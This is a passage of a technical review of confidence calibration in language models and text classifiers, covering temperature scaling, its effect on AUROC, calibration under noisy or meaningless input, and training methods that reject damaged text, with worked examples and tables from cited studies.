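At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the top option's lead over the runner-up, which is 2 in text A and 1 in text B, so confidence is higher on text A. At high temperatures, the other options matter more. Text A has two options tied for second, while one of text B's options is 14 behind the top one and gets little of the probability. Confidence therefore becomes higher on text B when T exceeds about 1.44, which is an ordinary value for a fitted temperature.

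Scaling to T = 5 reverses the confidence ranking of texts A and B. The new ranking is wrong if the model is right only about A, and correct if it is right only about B. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower AUROC on questions with three or more options.

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within each question, but AUROC compares confidence across questions, and scaling can change that ranking when there are more than two options. People often say it can't. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, write that temperature scaling preserves the rank order of confidence values and so leaves AUROC unchanged, but their questions had four options. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) made this distinction with a three-label example. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) also state correctly in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that temperature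 scaling can't repair a ranking with two options and won't necessarily repair one with more.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) derives the exact condition for a swap. If S is the sum of e^(−gap/T) over the losing options, confidence is 1 / (1 + S), so two texts swap order at the temperature where their sums are equal. They end up in a different order if their sums cross once anywhere between T = 1 and the chosen T, as those of texts A and B do before T reaches 5. The paper considers the effect negligible because very few inputs have equal sums at the chosen temperature, but the order can change without the sums being equal at that temperature.

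*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) treats the problem as more serious, warning that researchers could make a confidence score look better or worse at picking out reliable answers just by changing the scale of the logits. Reporting AUROC both before and after scaling would be sensible, especially with a large T like the 4.1 that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o.

### Calibrated models on word salad

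Gupta and colleagues tested whether better calibration would improve RoBERTa's response to meaningless text. They tried temperature scaling and two methods that change how the model is trained.

Ordinary training rewards a model for moving the right label's probability toward 100%. Label smoothing takes part of that target, 10% in this case, and spreads it evenly over all the labels. With three labels, the target becomes 93.3% for the right one and 3.3% for each of the others, so training penalizes 99.9% confidence even when the model is right.

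Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the model already handles well. If p is the probability of the right label, then

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

Gupta and colleagues set γ to 2, which reduces the loss to a hundredth of its ordinary value when p = 0.9 and to a quarter when p = 0.5. Training therefore does little to push an already high probability for the right answer closer to 100%.

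These are the results on MNLI. The last three columns give agreement on meaningless text, in percent.

| Method | Accuracy on clean text | ECE on clean text | Reordered or copied text | Importance-based changes | PBSMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.31% | 0.11 | 82.35 | 60.65 | 57.02 |
| Label smoothing | 86.89% | 0.06 | 81.85 | 59.51 | 56.30 |
| Focal loss | 86.98% | 0.05 | 80.39 | 60.32 | 56.49 |
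| Temperature scaling | 87.31% | 0.09 | 81.49 | 59.18 | 57.04 |

All three methods reduced ECE on clean text but barely changed agreement. Gupta and colleagues conclude that calibration doesn't improve the model's response to invalid inputs.

Temperature scaling does not change which answers the model gives, so it could not have changed agreement, which depends only on those answers. It could have changed the model's confidence on the meaningless text, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports that confidence after calibration.

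It is odd, then, that the temperature-scaling row differs from the uncorrected one, and the appendix doesn't explain why. Some of the difference looks like an averaging mistake. The paper's separate results for the four reordering and copying transformations average 81.5 without any correction, which matches the temperature-scaling figure rather than the 82.35 in the top row. The uncorrected figure for importance-based changes is 65.6 elsewhere in the paper, and leaving out CopyOne gives about 60.65. Gupta and colleagues also retrained models after tuning, so the rows may come from different training runs. Scaling may also have changed the importance scores, and therefore which words the transformations dropped or replaced.

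One can use an example in the paper to estimate how temperature scaling changed confidence. RoBERTa's confidence in "entailment" was 99.48% for the hypothesis "There is no clear beginning and end, it's a continuous cycle" and 99.60% after its words were shuffled. The appendix gives a fitted temperature of 3.21. At that temperature, confidence would be between 76% and 84% for the original and between 78% and 85% for the shuffled version, depending on how the other two labels share the remaining probability. Scaling would have lowered confidence for the shuffled version considerably, but left it far above 33%, an even split across the three labels, and not clearly below confidence for the original.

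Marjanović and colleagues state that confidence rises on highly perturbed data even after calibration. This claim has little support, since Feng and colleagues, whom they also cite, didn't test these calibration methods. A temperature T above 1 always makes a model less confident on a given text than it would be without scaling.

The results for label smoothing and focal loss are slightly more informative than those for temperature scaling, because retraining can change a model's answers. Agreement stayed within about two points of the uncorrected model's, so the retrained models probably relied on much the same cues. Their confidence on word salad could still have fallen.

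Temperature scaling also made calibration worse on one dataset, the SST-2 film reviews, where RoBERTa's ECE on clean text rose from 0.05 to 0.24. RoBERTa got only 6% of these reviews wrong, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.06 of the 0.24, and the rest must be underconfidence.

### When one token has nearly all the probability

Generative models can be a harder problem. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 language models from five developers. On multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the answer letter as the measure of confidence. Many instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests) gave nearly all the probability to one letter, so their confidence was almost the same on every question. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also did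 this, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probability more widely.

Müller and colleagues argue that temperature scaling can't recover information that the scores no longer contain. They didn't test this, and whether it applies depends on why the scores look alike.

If a model chooses between two options, answers with probabilities of 99.99% and 99.9999% look identical on a chart, but their logit gaps are 9.2 and 13.8. At T = 10, the probabilities become 71.5% and 79.9%. If answers with the larger gap are right more often, the original probabilities already contained that information, and scaling makes it visible without changing the ranking. If software has already rounded both probabilities to 100%, no T can separate them.

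Temperature scaling can't give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones if both have the same logit gap. Suppose the gap is 12 on every question and 60% of the answers are right. A T of about 29.6 gives every answer 60% confidence, which reduces ECE to zero, but AUROC is still 0.5. If misspelling a question cuts accuracy but leaves the gap at 12, temperature scaling can't lower confidence on that question without also lowering it on the others.

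Training that rewards right answers may be one cause of this concentration. Gao and colleagues point out that such a reward is highest when the model is certain. Suppose that, given what a model can work out, one answer has a 70% chance of being right and the only alternative has 30%. If the model gives the likelier answer with probability u, its expected reward is 0.7u + 0.3(1 − u). This is 0.58 when u is 0.7 and 0.70 when u is 1, so training pushes u towards 1. Expected log loss, in contrast, is lowest when u is 0.7.

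Gao and colleagues compared this kind of training with a method that scores the answer probabilities themselves, and applied temperature scaling to both. They tested four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters on exam questions with up to ten options. At an error rate of 20% among accepted answers, the models trained with the second method answered 12.3 to 38.2 percentage points more of the questions. Some of this gain came from higher accuracy, but their confidence was also better at separating correct answers from errors. Temperature scaling didn't make up for the difference in training, which supports Müller and colleagues' argument.

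### Applying the temperature before sampling

A fitted temperature can do much more if the model uses it while writing its answers. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their procedure measures confidence in a meaning rather than in a particular string of words:

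1. Fit one T on questions with known answers, dividing the logits by it at every token.
2. Have the model write ten answers to each new question at that temperature.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing, using a separate model to judge whether each follows from the other.
4. Take each group's share of the answers as the confidence in that meaning.

Lamb and colleagues also tried six other ways to turn the groups into confidence, most of which use the answers' probabilities as well as their number. A fitted T generally improved both calibration and ranking. The table shows how well the spread of answers over the groups separated right from wrong answers for Qwen-2.5-7B:

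| Questions | AUROC at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

The single temperature also did better overall than a method that fits a separate temperature for each token. Lamb and colleagues think this is because the more flexible method overfits to filler words.

The proof that scaling leaves answers unchanged applies to fixed options, not to meanings, so these gains are consistent with it. Suppose the right answer to a question is the United States, and a model's logits are 2.1 for "Canada", 2.0 for "USA" and 1.9 for "America". "Canada" is the most probable word at every T. At T = 0.1 it's also the most probable meaning, with 67% of the probability. At T = 1 it has 37%, while "USA" and "America" together have 63%, so the right meaning is now the most probable.

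Sampling at a higher temperature can also reveal differences in confidence that are hard to see in ten samples at T = 1. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 99% on one question and 99.99% on another, and each question has only one other possible answer. At T = 1, all ten samples will usually agree on both questions. At T = 3, the probabilities fall to 82% and 96%, so about two of the ten samples will differ on the first question and usually none or one on the second.

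Temperature scaling can help in Lamb and colleagues' tests and still fail for the models that Müller and colleagues describe, because it helps when the less likely tokens still contain some information about which questions are hard. If a model were equally certain of every token on easy and hard questions, changing T would add the same amount of disagreement to both. The two experiments also differ in that Lamb and colleagues asked for short written answers, while Müller and colleagues read the probability of a letter. Neither experiment used damaged text.

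Applying temperature while a model generates its answer can lower accuracy, whereas rescaling the probabilities afterward does not. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at a range of fixed temperatures and found that gains in AUROC came with lower accuracy.

High temperatures can also spoil the text. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested how well models can produce values that follow a required distribution. Most models' outputs stayed valid up to T = 1.5, but validity fell quickly above that, and Qwen3-4B produced almost no valid outputs at T = 5. Applying T = 9.9, as in the two-option example, to a classifier's finished scores is harmless, but generating answers at that temperature would probably produce gibberish.

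Raising the temperature at every token doesn't guarantee more varied answers. Mattei and Loureiro show this with a toy model that writes two tokens. The first is almost a coin flip (51% to 49%). If the model picks the slightly likelier token, the second is also almost a coin flip, but if it picks the other, one token has a 99% probability of coming next. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the first choice more even, so the model more often picks the token that leaves the second nearly certain. As a result, the entropy of the whole answer falls from 1.08 to 1.05.

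## Fitting the temperature to the noise, and why results are uneven

Engineers usually fit T on clean text, so it corrects the overconfidence a model has there, but noise often adds more. *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) measures how well such a T works on noisy text and proposes a way to raise T as the noise gets worse. On one of the paper's three tasks, the T fitted on clean text corrected almost none of the overconfidence.

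### A temperature fitted on clean text

That task was Emotion, a collection of Twitter messages that express anger, fear, joy, love, sadness or surprise. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on clean messages, then damaged the test messages with CharSwap, which swaps, inserts, deletes and replaces characters.

| Noise level | "feeling more confident" becomes | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE with clean-text T |
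|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.13% | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 10% | "beeling more confident" | 83.53% | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| 20% | "beeling more confdient" | 67.78% | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| 30% | "beeling more confdiet" | 51.60% | 0.291 | 0.284 |
| 40% | "beeKing more conDdiet" | 37.25% | 0.321 | 0.313 |
| 50% | "beeKipng more clonDdiet" | 31.15% | 0.301 | 0.292 |

ECE and accuracy together imply that BERT's mean confidence fell from at least 91% on clean text to at most 61% at the highest noise level. If BERT was overconfident at every confidence level on the noisy messages, which seems likely, its mean confidence fell by only 30 to 34 points while its accuracy fell by 62.

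The fitted T was only 1.03. If BERT has 90% confidence in one emotion and the other five share the rest equally, this T lowers its confidence to 89%. Lowering confidence from 61% to 31% would take a T of about 2.5.

Judging BERT against the original label is harsh at 50% noise, since few readers would recognize "confident" in "clonDdiet". But BERT was already badly overconfident at 20% noise, where most people could still read the message.

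The full benchmark adds a second model (RoBERTa), two tasks, and three more kinds of noise, each at five levels. The new tasks are QNLI, which involves deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and AG-News, which involves sorting news stories into four topics. The examples below come from a message whose clean version includes "quite sad and sorry for myself".

| Noise | What it does | Example |
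|---|---|---|
| CharSwap | Damages characters | "quite sMda and sorry for myself" |
| EDA | Substitutes synonyms and inserts, moves or deletes words at random | "quite pitiful and gloomy for myself" |
| WordNet | Substitutes synonyms from a lexical database | "quite pitiful and no-count for myself" |
| Embedding | Substitutes words with similar vectors | "rather pitiable and apologise for myself" |

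Zhang and colleagues kept the original labels throughout, although some substitutions may have changed the right answer.

Averaged over all noise types and levels, the clean-text T worked much better on some tasks than others:

| Task | Model | Clean-text T | ECE, uncorrected | ECE with clean-text T | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | BERT | 1.03 | 0.2167 | 0.2118 | 2% |
| Emotion | RoBERTa | 1.17 | 0.2437 | 0.2239 | 8% |
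| AG-News | RoBERTa | 1.46 | 0.0803 | 0.0512 | 36% |
| QNLI | RoBERTa | 1.47 | 0.1345 | 0.0891 | 34% |
| QNLI | BERT | 1.52 | 0.1330 | 0.0790 | 41% |
| AG-News | BERT | 1.71 | 0.0828 | 0.0493 | 40% |

The size of T explains most of this. BERT was almost calibrated on clean Emotion messages, so its fitted T was close to 1. On QNLI and AG-News, both models were already overconfident on clean text, and the T that corrected this also happened to remove some of the overconfidence from noise.

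So temperature scaling helped least on emotion, the task with the highest ECE under noise. The T fitted on clean text reduced that ECE by the smallest amount, in both absolute and percentage terms. Six results from three tasks can't establish a general law, but the mechanism is simple enough that we should expect the same pattern elsewhere. Good calibration on clean text is no reason to expect good calibration on noisy text, and it means that a T fitted on clean text will change the model's confidence very little.

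### Raising T as the outputs shift

Zhang and colleagues propose multiplying the clean-text T by a factor that grows with the noise:

T_noisy = (1 + shift) × T_clean

The shift is a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved, and they tried two. One is the relative rise in entropy, averaged over pairs of a clean text and its noisy copy:

shift = average of (H_noisy − H_clean) / H_clean

The other is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two collections of points. Here each point is the list of probabilities that the model gives for one text. A kernel k scores the similarity of two points, with 1 for identical points and values near 0 for distant ones. If x and x′ stand for outputs on clean texts and y and y′ for outputs on noisy ones, then

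MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

When the clean and noisy outputs have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The MMD grows as the outputs on noisy texts become less similar to those on clean texts.

Suppose a two-label classifier has a temperature T of 1.2 when fitted on clean text. Before any correction, its confidence is 95% on every clean text and 90% on every noisy copy.

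1. The entropy is 0.199 on clean text and 0.325 on noisy text, so the shift is 0.126 / 0.199 ≈ 0.64, and the new T is 1.64 × 1.2 ≈ 1.97.
2. For the MMD, take the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points. All the clean outputs are the same point, as are all the noisy ones, so the first two averages are 1. The points (0.95, 0.05) and (0.90, 0.10) have a similarity of 0.9975. The MMD is the square root of 2 − 1.995, or about 0.07, and the new T is 1.07 × 1.2 ≈ 1.28.

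| T | Confidence on noisy text |
|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 90% |
| 1.2 (fitted on clean text) | 86% |
| 1.28 (MMD) | 85% |
| 1.97 (entropy) | 75% |

The entropy version responds much more strongly because a small drop from near certainty produces a large proportional rise in entropy but only a short distance between two lists of probabilities.

This calculation doesn't use accuracy on the noisy text. The entropy version calibrates the classifier perfectly if it gets 75% of those texts right, but makes it underconfident if it gets 88% right. The formula is a rule of thumb that Zhang and colleagues don't derive, and there is no obvious reason why the right T should be proportional to the clean-text T.

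### How well it worked

The benchmark included two rivals besides ordinary temperature scaling. One was dropout sampling, with five runs per text. The other, ensemble temperature scaling, mixes three sets of probabilities. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes it as an attempt to make temperature scaling more flexible without changing the model's answers. In the notation used here,

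p = w₁ × softmax(z/T) + w₂ × softmax(z) + w₃ × 1/N

The weights sum to 1 and are fitted together with T. The last term gives every label the same probability, which limits confidence. With six labels and w₃ = 0.2, confidence can't exceed 83%, however large the gaps between logits. But the weights stay fixed after fitting, so the method applies the same mixture to clean and noisy texts.

These are the ECEs on noisy text, with the average T in brackets for the two versions that adapt it:

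| Task | Model | Dropout | Ensemble | MMD | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | BERT | 0.0972 | 0.0642 | 0.0266 (2.30) | 0.0401 (3.51) |
| QNLI | RoBERTa | 0.1038 | 0.0794 | 0.0342 (2.24) | 0.0350 (3.20) |
| AG-News | BERT | 0.0815 | 0.0455 | 0.0390 (1.82) | 0.0289 (2.53) |
| AG-News | RoBERTa | 0.0757 | 0.0454 | 0.0375 (1.58) | 0.0315 (2.14) |
| Emotion | BERT | 0.1939 | 0.1643 | 0.1545 (1.39) | 0.0755 (2.69) |
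| Emotion | RoBERTa | 0.2310 | 0.1767 | 0.1630 (1.62) | 0.0675 (2.98) |
| Average | | 0.1305 | 0.0959 | 0.0758 | 0.0464 |

Without correction, the average ECE was 0.1485. Dropout sampling barely improved on that, and ordinary temperature scaling lowered it to 0.1174. The entropy version did best overall. It had the lowest ECE in four of the six rows, and its percentage reductions relative to ensemble scaling averaged 46% across all six.

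The MMD version beat the entropy version on QNLI, where the entropy version's T of more than 3 was probably too high. On Emotion, the MMD version improved on ensemble scaling by only 6% for BERT and 8% for RoBERTa. The clean-text T also explains much of this failure. BERT's was 1.03, so multiplying it by about 1.35 raised it to only 1.39. The entropy version multiplied it by about 2.6. With a kernel whose maximum is 1, the MMD can't exceed the square root of 2, so the MMD version could not have raised BERT's T above about 2.49.

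Results also varied with the kind of noise. For BERT on Emotion, CharSwap reduced accuracy the most, and the entropy version set by far the highest T for it. The entropy version set the lowest T for Embedding noise. After calibration, ECE was higher for both of these than for EDA or WordNet. Replacing words with similar ones seems to have caused mistakes without lowering BERT's confidence much, so entropy was a weak sign of the errors. MMD was more sensitive to this noise.

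The entropy version did about as well as ensemble scaling at the lowest of the five noise levels, and better at levels two to five.

### When entropy gives the wrong signal

The entropy version assumes that noise makes a model less confident. This held in the Emotion experiments with BERT, where all four kinds of noise raised entropy. But Marjanović and colleagues found that disguised spellings made several models more confident on hate-speech posts.

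In such a case the method would do harm. If noise raised the example classifier's confidence from 90% to 95%, the shift would be −0.39, T would fall from 1.2 to 0.73, and confidence on noisy text would rise further, to 98%. If accuracy fell at the same time, the correction would add to the overconfidence it is meant to remove. Keeping T at or above its clean-text value would prevent this added overconfidence but would not remove what was already there. The MMD version can't lower T, because a distance is never negative, but it would also raise T when outputs change for a harmless reason.

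The method also works poorly when corruption hardly changes the model's confidence. On the word salad of Gupta and colleagues, RoBERTa's mean confidence fell by less than four points on MNLI and hardly at all on QQP. If every text had the mean confidence and the losing labels were equally likely, the entropy version would multiply T by about 2.5 on MNLI and by less than 1.1 on QQP. Both sets of texts were meaningless and needed a large correction, but the method can only amplify signs of uncertainty, however weak, that are already in the outputs.

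Delaunay found a hint that noise can affect calibration differently depending on the question format. On HANS, the heaviest typos raised the smallest decision model's ECE when it chose from a list of options, but lowered it by 0.014 on yes-or-no questions. The typos may have helped there by breaking up the shared words that mislead the model. The intervals for both changes include zero, so this might be chance.

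The entropy formula is hard to apply in practice because it compares each noisy text with its own clean version. Zhang and colleagues had the clean versions because they added the noise themselves, but anyone who had the clean version of a real message would simply classify that. Without clean versions, one would have to compare the average entropy of a batch of incoming messages with a stored average from clean text. But unfamiliar subjects can also raise a batch's entropy, and the right correction for that might be different.

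The batch also gets a single T. If half the messages are clean and half are garbled, that T will probably be too high for the clean half and too low for the garbled half. Zhang and colleagues report only ECE, so their results don't show whether confidence became any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Fitting on text damaged on purpose

A more direct approach is to corrupt the labelled examples before fitting T. It needs no assumption about entropy, because the labels show how much accuracy has fallen.

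In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) fitted the temperature of image classifiers on noisy images. They added random noise to the validation images at ten levels, chosen so that accuracy fell in even steps from normal to chance, and fitted one temperature to the whole mixture. Then they tested it on other kinds of damage, such as rotation, blur and fog.

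Compared with a T fitted on clean images, the new T reduced average ECE for nine of the eleven classifiers, in the best case from 0.158 to 0.053. For one classifier, the two temperatures gave almost equal ECE (0.049 and 0.050). For another, VGG19 trained on ImageNet, the new T raised ECE from 0.045 to 0.093, above the 0.057 it had with no correction.

The new T also did poorly on clean images, leaving ECE about as high as it was before any correction. Tomani and colleagues had better results on clean images with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy instead of dividing by a constant. This function can lower moderate confidence a lot and high confidence only a little, which helps if damaged inputs tend to produce moderate confidence, but not if the model is nearly certain about them.

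Zhang and colleagues didn't include a T fitted on noisy text among their rivals, although it would have been the natural one to beat. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* does fit T on noisy text, for six generative models answering multiple-choice questions in French. The noise consisted of missing apostrophes, missing accents and keyboard typos, in at most about 10% of words. This is what happened at the heavier of its two noise levels:

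| Model | T, clean text | T, noisy text | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | ECE, uncorrected | ECE with clean-text T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.17 | −1.79 | −1.03 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.22 | 1.22 | −1.31 | −1.46 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 0.80 | −0.68 | −1.41 | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.03 | 2.10 | −1.34 | −1.10 | 0.242 | 0.056 |
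| Gemma-3-12B | 1.89 | 1.81 | −1.16 | −0.81 | 0.168 | 0.061 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.38 | 2.37 | −0.63 | −0.49 | 0.166 | 0.031 |

The noise hardly changed the best T, so the T fitted on clean text worked well on noisy text. The Gemma models, which needed a T of about 2 on clean text, gained the most from it, in line with the results on QNLI and AG-News.

This result is less encouraging than it looks beside Emotion, because the noise had much milder effects. It lowered these models' accuracy by less than two points, whereas CharSwap at its lowest level lowered BERT's by almost ten. Confidence fell by about as much as accuracy, so nearly all the miscalibration on the noisy questions was already present on the clean ones, where a T fitted on clean text can correct it. Qwen3-32B would be the main concern under heavier noise. It was underconfident on clean text, so its T is below 1 and raises its confidence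 on every question, including any it can't read.

*Small Edits* also tried repairing the text first with LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker. At the heavier noise level, this restored between 0.21 and 0.92 points of accuracy. Repairing the text and then applying the clean-text T gave a lower log loss than either step alone for all six models at both noise levels. Repair can also turn wrong answers into right ones, which no choice of T can do.

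Small losses of accuracy can still matter for confidence thresholds like those Brom tested. For Jev in English, a mixture of typos, swapped words and missing punctuation reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 94.8%. All of the thresholds set on samples of clean text met their 95% target on clean test messages, but 75% of them missed it on noisy messages.

Temperature scaling helps little with this. A threshold chosen by counting right answers depends on the order of the confidences, and scaling mostly preserves that order. The threshold therefore has to be chosen again on text that resembles the noisy messages. Brom found that choosing a new threshold in every time window met the accuracy target more often when changes in the incoming text were making a model worse, but this requires a steady supply of labelled messages.

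In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) try to calibrate models without labels. Their system keeps training the model while it is in use, but only when the kind of question coming in changes. Across four small language models and four subject areas, it trained on 6% to 26% of the questions and reduced ECE by 56% to 78%. The questions changed from one subject to another, so the experiment doesn't show whether an influx of misspelled questions would trigger the training, or whether the training would then help.

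### A separate temperature for each token

If clean and damaged texts need different corrections, one could estimate a separate temperature for each prediction instead of each batch. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained a small add-on that estimates a temperature for every token a language model writes. It improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. They designed it to correct miscalibration from training on human feedback, which affects some tokens more than others, and they fitted it on ordinary text.

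Later evidence is less encouraging. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) concerns a way of speeding up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. Choosing the ideal temperature for each token with hindsight would have brought the small model's probabilities much closer to the large one's. But the add-ons trained to predict those temperatures did no better than a single T, and some did slightly worse. The aim was to match another model's probabilities rather than accuracy, so this doesn't refute the results of Xie and colleagues. It suggests that the right T for a token can be hard to predict even when a good one exists.

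The closest test under real corruption comes from speech recognition. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) ran OpenAI's Whisper, which writes a transcript token by token, on noisy recordings. They trained two small networks together. The first uses Whisper's probabilities, the token itself and a summary of the sound to flag tokens that are probably wrong despite a confidence of at least 70%. The second sets a temperature T above 1 for each flagged token. All other tokens keep their original confidence.

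In heavy noise, this reduced ECE from 0.086 to 0.036. Using a separate T for each noise level, which requires knowing exactly how loud the noise is, only reduced it to 0.082. Methods like that of Zhang and colleagues may have the same problem, because they also use one T for everything at the same noise level. A single T works when most predictions are too confident by a similar amount. Only 11% of Whisper's tokens were confident mistakes, and a T high enough to correct those would have made many of the others underconfident.

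Correcting only the suspect tokens also made results worse at moderate noise levels. The table gives the loudness of the speech relative to the noise, so negative numbers mean the noise was louder.

| Speech relative to noise | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| 0 to 5 dB | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 0.061 |
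| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 |

Huo and colleagues describe the harm in the middle of the range as mild, but ECE doubled between −5 and 0 dB. They had trained the two networks only on recordings at −5 dB or worse, and only about 30% of the tokens that the first network flagged were actually confident mistakes. At moderate noise levels, where Whisper was still well calibrated, the harm from lowering its confidence in wrongly flagged tokens probably outweighed the benefit of correcting the real mistakes.

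## Training models to be unsure of damaged text or to reject it

Further training might lead a model to give an intact sentence and its shuffled copy different confidence, which temperature scaling can't do if their logits are the same. Researchers have tried rewarding models for low confidence on damaged text and giving them a way to reject it.

### Rewarding uncertainty

Feng and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both tried to correct the overconfidence they had found with an entropy penalty, which adds a term to the usual training loss:

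loss = log loss on normal examples − λ × entropy on damaged examples

Training lowers the loss, so subtracting the entropy rewards the model for being unsure of damaged text, and λ sets the size of the reward. Feng and colleagues write the same objective as a quantity to maximize, which reverses the signs. Gupta and colleagues print a plus sign before the entropy, which would reward certainty. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because uncertainty on damaged text rose in their experiment.

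Suppose a model with three labels gives a shuffled sentence probabilities of 95%, 2.5% and 2.5%. The entropy of this prediction is 0.23, compared with 1.10 for an even split. With λ = 0.1, the value Gupta and colleagues used, moving to the even split lowers the loss by about 0.087. The loss would rise by about the same amount if the model's confidence in a right answer on normal text fell from 95% to 87%. A model that can't distinguish normal from damaged text therefore has to accept a higher loss on one to lower it on the other, which may be why large values of λ reduced accuracy on normal text.

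Feng and colleagues made their damaged examples by applying input reduction, which deletes words for as long as the model's answer stays the same, to the training set. They then ran input reduction again on the retrained models.

| Task | Words left, original model | Words left, retrained model | Change in accuracy on normal text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | +0.62 (to 78.03%) |
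| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | +0.01 (to 85.72%) |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | −0.07 (to 61.54%) |

Accuracy barely changed, and the answers no longer stayed the same when so many words were removed. The improvement was large only on SQuAD, and a hypothesis of 2.20 words is still very little to base an answer on.

### A threshold, an entropy penalty and an "invalid" label

Gupta and colleagues compared three ways to make RoBERTa reject word salad:

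- **Threshold:** reject a text if the model's confidence, after temperature scaling, is below a chosen value.
- **Entropy penalty with a threshold:** retrain with the penalty, then apply a threshold in the same way.
- **Invalid class:** add "invalid" to the list of labels and train the model to choose it for damaged text.

They used held-out training examples to choose each threshold, taking the value that caught the most damaged text while keeping accuracy on normal text within 3% of the original. For the two retraining methods, they applied all nine of their destructive transformations to a random half of the training set.

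The table shows the share of damaged texts that each method caught, with the change in accuracy on normal text, in points, in brackets.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Threshold | Entropy penalty with threshold | Invalid class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.31% | 57.95% (−3.91) | 89.22% (−1.20) | 97.10% (−1.87) |
| SNLI | 90.87% | 54.68% (−2.86) | 93.54% (−1.22) | 98.41% (+0.01) |
| QQP | 90.70% | 29.20% (−0.45) | 88.72% (−0.41) | 95.24% (−0.62) |
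| MRPC | 89.46% | 36.82% (0.00) | 99.43% (−1.22) | 99.78% (−0.73) |
| SST-2 | 94.04% | 35.79% (−3.67) | 95.41% (−1.38) | 96.35% (−1.26) |

(For QQP, the paper elsewhere prints an original accuracy of 94.04%. If that is the right figure, each method cost almost four points there.)

The plain threshold did badly, especially on QQP, where RoBERTa's mean confidence was almost the same on intact and meaningless text. Temperature scaling couldn't help much because, on the three datasets with two labels, it doesn't change how texts rank by confidence.

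Accuracy also understates how much normal text a threshold rejects, because it doesn't fall when the threshold rejects a text that the model would have got wrong. On MNLI, the threshold rejected between 3.9% and 16.6% of the normal pairs. The higher figure assumes that it also rejected every pair the model had misjudged.

The invalid class caught more damaged text than any other method on every dataset. But the entropy penalty is more direct if the aim is to correct the model's confidence rather than to filter its input. It reduced the agreement between RoBERTa's answers before and after the damage to an average of 35%, and considerably lowered the model's confidence on damaged text.

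### Damage the model didn't train on

These detection rates are for kinds of damage that the retrained models had already seen. To test whether rejection carries over, Gupta and colleagues trained models with an invalid class on one transformation at a time and tested each on all nine. This is part of the result, as the percentage of damaged texts caught:

| Trained on | Shuffle | CopySort | Replace | Drop | PBSMT |
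|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 99.6 | 98.8 | 49.5 | 32.9 | 52.3 |
| CopySort | 67.8 | 99.97 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Replace | 49.2 | 3.7 | 99.1 | 19.3 | 65.2 |
| Drop | 94.4 | 97.7 | 82.9 | 94.8 | 42.0 |
| PBSMT | 21.3 | 36.5 | 76.6 | 58.6 | 98.6 |

Averaged over all nine models, detection was 99% on the transformation used in training and about 60% on the other eight. Training on sorted, reversed or shuffled words carried over almost perfectly to the other ways of reordering them, but poorly to Drop, which deletes the least important half of the words, and to PBSMT, the output of a crude translation system.

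Drop and PBSMT were also the two transformations that crowd workers least often called incomprehensible. Perhaps they resemble normal text more than the others, so a model has to learn subtler signs of damage to detect them. This would explain why the model trained on Drop did best on unseen damage, at 87% on average. Such a filter would probably work better if it were trained on the mildest damage it has to reject, as well as on obvious gibberish.

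### Why typing errors need a different target

Gupta and colleagues say that a model should withstand small changes to a text and reject large ones. Typing errors usually count as small changes, even when they look bad. In the Emotion experiments, BERT still labelled 68% of messages correctly at a 20% noise level. Rejecting all of those messages would lose 68 right answers for every 32 wrong ones it prevented, which makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good.

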